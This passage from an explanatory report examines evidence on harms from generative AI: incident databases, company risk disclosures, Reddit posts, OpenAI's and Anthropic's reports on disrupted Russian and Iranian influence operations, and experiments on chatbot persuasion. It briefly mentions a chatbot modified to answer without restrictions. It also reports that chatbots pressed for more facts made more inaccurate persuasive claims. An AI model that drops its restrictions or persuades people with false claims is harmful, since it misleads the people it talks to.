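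The goals are also partly guesswork. The people responsible seldom explain their motives in news reports, and Marchal and colleagues describe their labels as an "educated guess" at the main goal of each case. In February 2024, two activist groups used AI to recreate the voices of people killed in school shootings, hoping to press Congress to act on gun violence. Marchal and colleagues discuss this campaign under "reach", the goal of getting a message to as many people as possible, but their list of strategies puts appeals for gun reform in the voices of dead victims under opinion manipulation. Both labels are reasonable, so the case is hard to classify. A website of invented news is even harder to classify, since some people run such sites for advertising revenue and governments run them for propaganda.

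The datasets differ on what counts as misuse and what counts as carelessness. Marchal and colleagues' profit category includes a strategy called "shirking", in which people generate fake documents, such as legal filings, to save themselves work. Li and colleagues classify unchecked legal filings as improper use, not malicious use. The case of Aarons, the New Mexico lawyer, could therefore be classified as misuse in one dataset and carelessness in the other.

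In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used what the systems could already do, often with little technical skill. This result depends less on anybody's motives. Outside research, Marchal and colleagues found only two attacks on the systems themselves: a tool that lets artists spoil their pictures as training data, and a chatbot that someone had modified to answer without restrictions. They caution that other attacks may have gone unpublicised.

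### Who was harmed

Li and colleagues included accidents as well as misuse, so their collection gives more information about how harm happens. For each incident they recorded up to two affected parties, up to two harms and every "failure mode", their term for a problem that led to the harm.

Problems with use were the most common, at 301, compared with 118 for development and testing, 112 for design and 9 for the way a company released its system. Malicious use accounted for 198, undisclosed or unwelcome use (such as students cheating or a publisher replacing an illustrator) for 80, and improper use for 23. In another 7, it was unclear whether anyone had used AI at all. These four figures add up to 308, so 301 is probably the number of incidents with at least one such problem, or 60% of the total. The tendency to invent facts, which gets a lot of attention from developers, appears 56 times.

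Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. Harms to autonomy, such as impersonation, were the most common, and all but one affected third parties. Political and economic harms affected society, again with one exception. Only damage to reputation tended to affect those who had dealt with the system directly, a group in which Li and colleagues include its developers as well as its users.

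Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in *Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2024). As Li and colleagues describe it, they used language models to classify 639 incident reports about AI of all kinds. The vast majority of the incidents harmed the person interacting with the system, and most of the harm was not malicious.

The disagreement about malice is smaller than it looks. Malicious use was the largest single cause in Li and colleagues' collection, but it accounted for 198 of the 499 incidents (40%), so most weren't malicious there either.

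The disagreement about victims is harder to dismiss. Li and colleagues attribute it to the nature of the technology, with some justification. Someone with a grudge can use a voice cloner to harm a person who has never heard of the product, but can do little with software that scores loan applications. Hutiri and colleagues also found that speech generators mostly hurt people other than the user. Li and colleagues' own figures offer slight support too. Invented facts, the failure that most often hurts users, were a common cause of harm from systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common cause for images, video and audio. One would expect this pattern if fakes shift the harm onto outsiders.

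But the coding rules could account for part of the gap. Li and colleagues count people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally. That probably excludes a job applicant rejected by hiring software, whom a looser rule could easily include. When an incident involved more than two kinds of harm, the coders kept only the two most severe, and they judged severity partly by the size of the affected party, so harm to a lone user would often be dropped first. Someone would have to code the same incidents under both sets of rules to find out how much of the gap comes from the rules. It's fairly safe to say that publicly reported harm from generative AI falls mainly on non-users, but it's less certain how much other kinds of AI differ.

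Even that conclusion applies only to harm from single events, because both databases that Li and colleagues used define an incident that way. AIAAIC's definition adds that the event is "sudden". Harm that builds up over months has no particular date on which a journalist could report it. Li and colleagues give the examples of addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking through over-reliance, and they suspect that such harms fall largely on users. If so, the databases leave out harms that would make the balance between users and outsiders more even.

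### Which harms companies tell investors about

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three databases into a much larger collection of 9,001 incidents. It runs from January 2016 to September 2026 and covers every kind of AI. About two thirds of the incidents come from the OECD's monitor.

One language model labelled every incident, and a second recoded a tenth of them. Their agreement on the affected party was good (a kappa between 0.76 and 0.83), although both models come from the same company and may make some of the same mistakes. A human coder checked 100 incidents and agreed closely with the main model (a kappa of 0.92 across all the labels). The codebook required the models to label harm reported to have occurred and ignore harm that was only feared, though an allegation in a lawsuit counted.

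Each incident has a single label for the party that suffered most directly: an individual, a group, an organisation, society, nature or some other living entity. The label doesn't record whether an individual was the user. The man who ate bromide and a woman in a pornographic fake would both be labelled "individual", so the largest collection can't be used to settle the disagreement between Li and Velázquez.

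Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned investors about these harms. Companies listed in the United States must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers searched 18,229 filings by 328 companies for passages about AI risks and sorted both the passages and the incidents into the same 24 types. They counted an incident as disclosed if a company behind the system mentioned that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular report, or if it reported the incident itself. They could check this for 1,901 incidents.

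Half of these belonged to a type of risk that the company never disclosed. The share varied enormously with the kind of harm:

- For system failures, such as security flaws, false information and unreliable behaviour, companies had disclosed the type of risk in 67% of 796 incidents.
- For "social system harms", meaning disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the shared information environment and concentration of power, they had done so in 2% of 169 incidents.

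Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the gap between reported incidents and the risks that companies disclose to investors. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that its AI might produce harmful content. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention this type of risk before or afterwards.

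The undisclosed share also varied with who was harmed. It was 41% when the victim was an individual or an organisation, 53% for groups and 78% for society. Since the overall share was about half, society can have been the main victim in no more than roughly a quarter of the matched incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason for the pattern is financial. Someone whose privacy a company has violated can sue or complain to a regulator, and the harm then becomes a cost that investors care about. When a harm is spread across the whole public, nobody in particular has a claim. They acknowledge that they observed filings, not costs, so companies may also be hiding social harms that do threaten their profits.

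The gap between 67% and 2% depends somewhat on how the incidents are categorized. When Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents and filings by seven broad areas of risk, the undisclosed share of social system harms fell from 98% to 58%, while the share for system failures stayed at 33%. Their rule for political fakes may also matter. A fake made by a campaign, a government or a named group counts as disinformation, while a single fake of unknown origin counts as false information, and therefore as a system failure. Identifying who made a fake would thus move the incident from a category that companies usually disclose to one that they almost never disclose.

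A very general warning can also count as disclosure. In one incident, facial recognition software from Microsoft and another company read black basketball players' faces as showing more negative emotions than white players' faces. This counts as disclosed because Microsoft had warned that datasets might "contain biased information". The undisclosed share of representational harms fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since then, but such general warnings may explain much of the improvement.

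Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 in the comparison, partly because the reports name no company behind the system in 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse cases. A newspaper can describe a fake video without knowing what software produced it. The missing names limit how the public record can be used, since closing a fraudster's account requires knowing which company holds it. The comparison also leaves out companies that were private at the time, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

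### What users post about themselves

Someone who can't stop talking to a chatbot is unlikely to appear in a newspaper but may well write about it online. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. A language model picked out about 575,000 that described harm or distress related to AI. The model then derived categories from the posts and sorted the posts into them. More than 70% concerned harm to the person writing.

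| Subject of the post | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frustration and dissatisfaction | 259,820 | 45% |
| Invented facts and other errors | 94,005 | 16% |
| Psychological distress, of which: | 82,024 | 14% |
| – anxiety about AI | 40,959 | 7% |
| – addiction and dependence | 19,100 | 3% |
| – grief over a lost AI companion | 8,477 | 1.5% |
| – severe crises, including self-harm | 5,393 | 1% |
| Fraud and impersonation | 16,076 | 3% |
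| Deepfakes | 14,929 | 3% |
| Discrimination against demographic groups | 5,546 | 1% |
| Political disinformation | 2,087 | 0.4% |

These are selected categories, and one post can appear in several of them. Frustration is so common partly because people who describe another problem are usually frustrated too. Many of these posts are routine product complaints, which Rowe and colleagues consider a lower priority for policymakers.

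Even so, political disinformation rarely appears in these posts, in sharp contrast to the press-based collections. Marchal and colleagues looked only at misuse, so the fairest comparison leaves out the complaints and counts only posts about fraud, deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and political disinformation. Political disinformation accounts for only about 6% of the labels on those posts, while shaping opinion made up 27% of Marchal and colleagues' tactic counts. The two studies cover different periods and define their categories differently, but the gap is still large.

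Psychological harm appears in both kinds of source, but with different victims. In Li and colleagues' incidents, its most common cause was malicious use, and those cases largely involved people who had been put into pornography without their knowledge. On Reddit, it is mostly the writer's own anxiety, dependence or grief. Some of this distress doesn't result from any particular use of AI. Someone who worries that AI will take their job may never have used a chatbot, and the grid has no row for them because there is no user with an objective to record.

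Users' grief over losing AI companions is also hard to classify. Posts about it surged in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and initially withdrew the older GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o for good. The users had wanted company or conversation and were themselves harmed, but the harm came from the developer's decision to end the service. Rowe and colleagues suggest advance notice, gradual withdrawal and a way to keep old chats. Someone looking for malicious users or false answers would not think of these remedies.

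Like the press reports, the Reddit figures don't show what proportion of AI users are harmed. Rowe and colleagues chose the 1,000 communities because they had the highest proportions of posts about AI harm, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The filter was deliberately broad, and when the researchers checked 50 of the posts it had accepted, about 15 didn't belong. They relied on the later sorting to remove such errors, but 45% and 14% are best read as rough proportions of what people complain about in communities where they complain about AI.

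### Harms that go unreported

Journalists' choices about what to cover can make a rarer misuse look more common in an incident database. Suppose there were 100 political fakes and 10,000 voice frauds against pensioners in one year, and the press covered one in five of the fakes and one in a thousand of the frauds. A database built from this coverage would contain 20 fakes and 10 frauds. Researchers can't correct for this because nobody knows the true rates of coverage. Marchal and colleagues expect the press to miss uses that have no human audience, such as disguising malicious code to get it past a filter. Li and colleagues add that companies have little reason to publicise the problems they find in their own products, and that employees and students often hide their use of AI.

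Users' posts help with harms that people feel but newspapers ignore. They don't help much when victims are unaware of the harm, as is often the case with over-trust. A person who believes a wrong answer and never finds out has nothing to post. The man who ate bromide entered the medical literature only because he became ill enough to go to hospital. Rowe and colleagues have about 28,000 posts on invented facts, many of which must come from people who caught the error. A fall in that number next year could mean that the models had become more accurate or that users had stopped checking. One of the Reddit categories has "over-reliance" in its name, but it covers compulsive use and emotional attachment, not the habit of acting on wrong answers.

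Stereotype exposure is even less visible. Someone who asks for a picture of a nurse and gets a woman sees nothing odd, and it usually takes a comparison of many outputs to reveal a pattern. The report on basketball players' faces came from a researcher who had run a set of photographs through the software. Allmendinger and colleagues describe another incident in which researchers tested five speech recognition systems and found higher error rates for black speakers. The number of such incidents in a database may therefore depend on how many researchers looked for them.

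Journalists are keen to report influence operations but may see only the ones that fail. Readers taken in by a fake account don't complain about it, and a reporter who finds a network of fake accounts often can't tell which AI system wrote the posts or whether anyone believed them. The company that runs the system can at least see what the account holders asked for.

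## What AI companies see in their own services

Newspapers seldom learn what a propagandist or a distressed person typed into a chatbot, but the company that runs the chatbot can look it up. The company has records of accounts it has banned for abuse and logs of everyone else's conversations. The banned accounts mostly contain evidence of harm that users did, or meant to do, to other people. The ordinary logs are a better place to look for harm to the users themselves.

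Companies have published a good deal about the accounts they have banned, especially those used for influence operations. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### A Russian front in Latin America

In October 2026 OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. It named the Russian operation "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, a woman the operators invented as the head of a Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The centre employed local people,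 who did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though they also meddled in local politics. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes a fake recording of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released another fake recording, in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

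The episode that spread furthest began in Peru. The operators reported that they had posed as the regional education authority in emails telling schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a nationalist movement before and during the Second World War. Some Ukrainians admire him, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one school held such an event. A Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

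The operators used ChatGPT to write some of this propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings, but most of the time they used it to write reports to an unidentified superior. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators were using AI to do less work, much as other people do, and that this helped get them caught.

This makes the user's objective awkward to record. Someone who asks for help with a progress report wants ordinary office work, so the request by itself belongs in the bottom row of the grid, but the operation it served belongs in the top row. Classifying the operation makes more sense, because a warning about checking facts would be pointless here. But the usual remedies for malicious users don't achieve much either. The evidence in the accounts was more valuable than blocking them, because if ChatGPT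 had refused to write the reports, the operators would presumably have written them themselves, and the fake recordings would still have circulated.

### Working out who wanted what

OpenAI's investigators had the operators' own paperwork, which discussed wages, hiring and firing, while Marchal and colleagues had to guess at people's goals from news stories. The investigators concluded that the Russian group probably controlled the research centre, rather than just watching it or working for it. They also found that the operators asked about Politology, a successor to the influence work of the Russian mercenary company Wagner, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. That suggests a connection, but OpenAI didn't attribute the operation to a particular group or government agency.

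Reports that people write for their bosses are good evidence of what they were trying to do, but not of what they achieved. These operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and OpenAI warned against taking their claims of impact at face value.

The Iranian operation used ChatGPT more directly, to polish long English articles about the war between the United States and Iran and to write emails offering them to editors under seven false names. OpenAI found almost 100 articles published or republished under those names, in roughly a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian. Linvill thought AI had done more than save the operators time, because it produced language convincing enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier.

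OpenAI said the activity looked like the work of "a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", though it couldn't identify the actor. If so, the people using the accounts were working for money, on behalf of a client who wanted the propaganda. Closing the accounts inconveniences the contractor, but the client can hire another one, and a company that sees only the contractor's prompts may never learn who the client is.

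### A think tank with borrowed names

Two months earlier, OpenAI had banned another group of accounts, very likely from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" with an address in Israel. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes in some detail what was and wasn't done with AI.

The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, mostly asking for English social media posts that linked to the institute's articles, and told it to hide any linguistic clue that the writer was Russian. They also had it write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack, inviting them to follow the institute. One operator produced German posts criticising Ukraine and the German government. Another made logos for a dozen channels on the messaging app Telegram and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels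 were doing.

The institute's website, which ChatGPT didn't write, had an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia and a lot of stolen scholarship. Of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. One was a study of migration policy by three researchers at the Migration Policy Institute. The site credited it to Kate Howell, an Australian professor of food science, and used a real photograph of her on her page.

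Other researchers were also on the list of experts. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor who works on trustworthy AI, said she had no association with the institute and found the situation disturbing. At least three current and former experts of an American think tank were listed too, and none had heard of the institute, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*. Two of the listed scholars, Shlomo Avineri and Jiang Ping, had died before the institute was founded. Khan and Prithula's taxonomy covers people who have died, so it can include these two.

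It's debatable whether generative AI caused the damage to these researchers. Anyone with a web browser could have copied the articles and the photograph, and ChatGPT only helped advertise the result. Filing the case under AI in an incident database would be accurate for the posts but would mislead readers about what happened to Howell.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds the missing comparison, "uplift", which is how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it. The report assesses uplift by the speed, scale and depth of their work. For the Burke Institute's researchers, the uplift seems close to zero. It was probably larger for the Iranian articles, if Linvill is right about the language. Uplift is always an estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened without AI.

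### How the impact scale works

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* (2020). Investigators rarely know what an operation was meant to achieve, so Nimmo based the scale on what they can observe from outside: how many platforms and communities the content reaches, and whether it gets into traditional media or political debate.

| Category | How far the content has travelled | A case that OpenAI rated at this level |
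|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | False claims on X that someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The Iranian operation's social media comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some sign that real people have picked it up | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Beyond social media, into established media | The Iranian operation's articles |
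| 5 | A prominent person, such as a politician, takes it up | The Russian operation in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response, some other concrete action, or a call for violence | None so far |

Most of the operations that OpenAI tracks score no higher than 2, and the Russian one is the first it has rated 5. NPR attributes the rating to the Polish politician's response to the Bandera story. CyberScoop also cites the fact-checks and official denials, which tend to come only once a false story has spread too widely to ignore.

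The rating could arguably be higher or lower. The politician only proposed a ban, which is not yet a policy. But if a forged email caused a school in Lima to hold an event, that is arguably a concrete action, and another rater could have chosen Category 6. The press stories show that the event took place, but not that the email caused it, and the account of the email comes from operators known to have claimed credit for other people's work. OpenAI may have better evidence, but if it doesn't, its highest rating relies partly on the operators' own claims.

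A bigger limitation is that the scale rates how far an operation spreads but doesn't measure any change in the people targeted, as Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* makes clear. The Iranian articles reached Category 4 because real outlets ran them. One of those outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, yet the articles often drew few comments or reactions. It is unclear whether many people read them without responding or hardly anyone read them. An experiment would be needed to find out whether such texts change minds.

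The scale also affects what OpenAI can learn by comparing operations. OpenAI reports that operations that place stories in real media tend to reach further than those that rely on fake social media accounts. This is plausible, but an operation gets a 4 on the scale by getting into established media, so a comparison based on these ratings would be partly circular.

Some operations don't need a wide audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits campaigns that seek to go viral but has proved limited for others. A propagandist trying to win over one minister's adviser could succeed completely and still score 1. OpenAI ran into this problem in 2025, when it rated the public side of an operation at the low end of Category 2 but lacked the evidence to rate the covert side, which included social engineering (tricking particular people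 into giving access or information).

Even for public campaigns, a rating can be based on little evidence. In October 2024, OpenAI rated an operation that ran a fake African news brand as Category 3, largely because of its apparent "information partnerships". By August 2025, the brand's main account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts appeared to have been shared more than four times.

### Everyone harmed by one operation

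A Category 5 rating does not identify who was harmed. The Russian case harmed many people, and they need different kinds of help. The remedies in the last column are examples.

| Affected party | What happened to them | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of La Paz | Heard a false warning that their water was about to be cut off | A fast and credible denial |
| The Ukrainian consul in Ecuador | Appeared to insult the people of the host country | Platforms removing the recording |
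| Schools in Lima, and the education authority | Got political instructions from an impostor, who borrowed the authority's name | A phone call to check the email |
| The research centre's local staff | Worked for a foreign propaganda group in good faith | Someone telling them who their employer was |
| Ukrainians abroad | Lost standing, and some faced a proposed entry ban | Reporters tracing the story to its source |

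Allmendinger and colleagues allow only one label, which would probably be "society" here, so the consul and the staff would not be counted. The label would also depend on which newspaper the coder read. A story about the water rumour would be about the public, while a story about the recording in Ecuador could easily be coded as harm to an individual. Li and colleagues allow two affected parties, which would still leave out most of the table.

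The local staff are the easiest to overlook, because they weren't targeted or smeared and were presumably paid. But they may find it hard to explain that job to their next employer, and the experts who agreed to talk to them may have similar trouble. A press report on the fake recordings would have had no reason to mention the staff. They are on the list because the operators discussed personnel matters in reports that ChatGPT helped write.

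The Burke Institute harmed a similar range of people despite its lower rating. Most of its posts got few views, so they probably did the public little harm. But Howell's name was still attached to someone else's work, which could harm her if her colleagues were among the few who saw it.

### How companies divide up misuse

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams and fraud, and illicit distillation, which means using a model's output without permission to train another model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) groups its cases into three categories, which are scams, covert influence operations and "virtual targeting".

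Most of these headings describe an activity, which is only a rough guide to what the user wants. "Scams" and "influence operations" indicate the user's aim fairly well. "Cyber operations" is a poor guide, because Anthropic uses it for suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and people with political motives, who might all break into the same server with the same prompts. Anthropic also describes the type of actor separately, which in practice restores much of the information about motive.

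Only some headings imply a victim. Surveillance harms the people being watched, such as the dissidents in some of Anthropic's cases. Distillation chiefly harms the developer, a party the grid leaves out. A company has good reason to care about people copying its product, but a public body listing harms from AI would be unlikely to put that next to biological weapons.

Neither company has a heading for harassment, although press reports regularly describe bullying and sexual humiliation. The companies' reports also have no heading for stereotype exposure or over-trust, because they are about people who set out to abuse a service. A reader who relied on them alone would conclude that AI is dangerous only when someone deliberately misuses it.

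The cases AI companies publish can't be used to estimate how common each kind of abuse is. Anthropic says that its cases aren't typical and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. It gives 40 pages to influence operations and four to scams and fraud, whereas the Reddit users studied by Rowe and colleagues posted about fraud and impersonation nearly eight times as often as about political disinformation. Choosing cases for novelty tends to underrepresent abuses that investigators already know well, such as romance scams, however many people lose their savings to them.

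### What outsiders can check

Journalists have confirmed a good deal of what OpenAI published about these operations, because propaganda has to appear in public to work. OpenAI didn't name the outlets that ran the Iranian articles, but reporters found some of them. NBC News counted at least 21 pieces by four of the false authors in the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, according to NPR. Fortune telephoned Aaronson. Anyone could compare the Burke Institute's articles with the originals, and after OpenAI's report the site changed the credit on the migration article from Howell to one of its real authors.

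The link between the public material and a particular set of accounts is harder to verify. The Burke Institute says that it is a legitimate think tank and that a third party's promotion of its publications isn't evidence that the two work together. OpenAI couldn't determine how the operators in Russia were related to the institute or to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented it. Only OpenAI has the prompts, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence would support a stronger or weaker conclusion.

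OpenAI is also an interested party in some of these cases. The false claims about ChatGPT users' data, which OpenAI attributes to a Chinese operation, were aimed at the company. In June 2026 it exposed foreign accounts that had joined the American argument over data centres, which it is spending heavily to build. CyberScoop noted that OpenAI wasn't neutral on the subject, but added that the company hadn't blamed foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition. OpenAI rated those campaigns 1 and 2, and a company that wanted to discredit its opponents would have been tempted to rate them higher. Nimmo, who wrote that report, now works at OpenAI and so applies his own scale to his employer's cases. Nothing suggests that he does it badly, but a second rater from outside the company would be easy to add and would show whether his ratings are fair.

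The other limitation is that a company sees only its own service, however honest its reporting. CyberScoop reports that the Russian and Iranian groups also used other AI tools. If an operator writes scripts with one company's model and makes recordings with another's, each company has only part of the evidence. Neither has any if the operator instead runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer.

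### Harm to users in ordinary conversations

Investigators looking for propagandists can start from a suspicious account. Harm to users is harder to find because it is scattered among an enormous number of ordinary chats. To measure it, investigators have to decide what counts as a sign of harm, use software to search a sample of conversations for it, check some of the results by hand and calculate a rate. Each of these steps can change the rate substantially.

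OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users express suicidal thoughts to it in a given week. This is a share of users, and the share of conversations could be far smaller, because a person in distress may also have dozens of chats about cooking or homework. The share of users over a year depends on how many of the same people are counted each week. If they were the same people every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%. If they were different people each week, and the total number of users stayed the same, it would be 52 times as high, or 7.8%. The true share must lie somewhere between, but a crisis service planning for a year couldn't work it out from the weekly figure alone.

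Rare signs are also easy to overcount. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users express suicidal thoughts in a week, and that the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be right. An analyst who counted every flag would report a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%. An estimate of a rate this low is reliable only if the software is very accurate or people check what it flags.

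Reading users' conversations is slow, unpleasant work. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group assigned to go through millions of ChatGPT messages, who couldn't keep up with the disturbing content. One former member compared the work to reading people's diaries. Chatbot users, like diarists, don't write for researchers, so a company can't simply hand the logs to outsiders to check its figures. Users who learned that it had done so might stop confiding in the chatbot, including those it was helping.

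Even a perfect count would show how many people were in distress, not how many were harmed by AI. Someone who mentions suicide to a chatbot may have felt that way for years, and may leave the conversation feeling better, worse or the same. The log can contain a hazard, such as a reply that encourages self-harm, but not the harm itself, which happens after the conversation. Emotional reliance is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a person who talks to a chatbot every night might have withdrawn from friends because of it, or might have had no one to talk to in the first place. To tell these apart, researchers would have to follow people over time and ask about the rest of their lives, preferably with a comparison group who used the chatbot less.

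Logs are more useful than press reports or Reddit posts for studying over-trust, because they record wrong answers even when the user never noticed them. With the log, the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning could have seen what he asked, what ChatGPT answered and whether he questioned the answer, but they would still have needed information from the hospital to know that he acted on it. Logs also don't show whether a user who stops asking questions was satisfied or went to check the answer elsewhere.

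AI companies are better placed than outsiders to measure stereotypes because they can examine more of their systems' outputs. A company could count how many of all the nurses its system drew in a month were women. It could also compare the pictures that users kept with the ones they asked the system to redo.

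## Experiments on AI persuasion and propaganda

The grid classifies influence operations as a harm to society, which assumes that propaganda affects the people who see it. OpenAI's impact ratings can't be used to test this assumption, but researchers can test it by exposing some people, and not others, to propaganda or a persuasive chatbot.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually recruit people online for a small payment and ask how strongly they agree with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The treatment group talks to a chatbot that argues for the statement, and the control group talks to one about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone answers the question again. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the conversation they had.

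In an invented example, researchers ask 2,000 people whether their city should ban cars from its centre. Half of them then talk to a chatbot that favours the ban, and the other half chat about gardening. Both groups start with an average agreement of 40. The first group ends at 52. The second ends at 43, perhaps because answering the question once made people think about it. The chatbot's effect is therefore 9 percentage points (52 − 43), not the first group's full rise of 12.

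These figures are points on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 29 still opposes the ban. An effect of this size could change no votes, or many if a lot of people started just below the midpoint.

### What a conversation with a chatbot can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults hold more than 91,000 conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. The models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants could leave after two exchanges but stayed for nine minutes on average.

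Lin and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments around real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The models included GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek (The Star, *Studies*, 2025). Another 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles took part before their own elections (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026).

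*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm.

| Experiment | Immediate effect | Effect remaining later | Accuracy of the chatbots' claims |
|---|---|---|---|
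| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% after a month (GPT-4o only) | 81% accurate |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 2–3 points in the US; about 10 among opponents in Canada and Poland | About a third after a month | Mostly accurate, but less so for right-leaning candidates |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months | Varied widely between models |

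The effect on the US presidential race was small even among voters who favoured the other candidate. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters by 1.5. Most Americans had probably already made up their minds about both candidates. In Massachusetts, where Lin and colleagues tested a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits.

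Models were most persuasive when they filled a conversation with checkable claims. In the 2025 British experiments, telling a model to use facts and evidence raised the persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. It also cut the share of accurate claims made by the newer version of GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. David Rand, a senior author of both 2025 papers, suspects that a model pressed for more facts eventually runs out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had lied.

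The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9. It also persuaded people to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group gave, while the canvassers raised donations by 7 pence. The debaters still trailed the AI after eight hours of coaching, but its lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write at human speed and in messages of about 50 words.

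That last result matters for influence operations, which mostly publish articles, posts and comments. A social media comment has no room for the roughly 37 checkable claims that the unrestricted AI made in a typical conversation. But written propaganda can still work. The comparisons reported from the 2025 experiments imply that reading a 200-word message moved people by about 7 points.

### Articles from a working propaganda site

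Researchers supplied the persuasive material in these experiments. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) instead tested material that a real operation had published. DC Weekly looked like an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other outlets. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them with a slant. The change was discovered partly because the published text contained notes from the software about its instructions.

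Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles the site published from April to November 2023. After the site switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period earlier that year, and it covered a wider range of topics. The researchers also showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn at random from before and after the switch. Both kinds made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible.

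The earlier *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) also found AI text about as persuasive as real covert propaganda. AI therefore gave DC Weekly more articles without making each one more persuasive. Even the increase in quantity may not be due to AI, because the operators may have changed other things at the same time. Wack and colleagues report no later follow-up or check of the articles' accuracy.

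The survey probably also missed DC Weekly's most harmful articles. The site helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, and members of the US Congress repeated one claiming that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. The thousands of rewritten articles seem to have served mainly to make the site look like a newspaper, and ten articles drawn at random from each period would mostly be of this kind.

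### From a paid participant to the public

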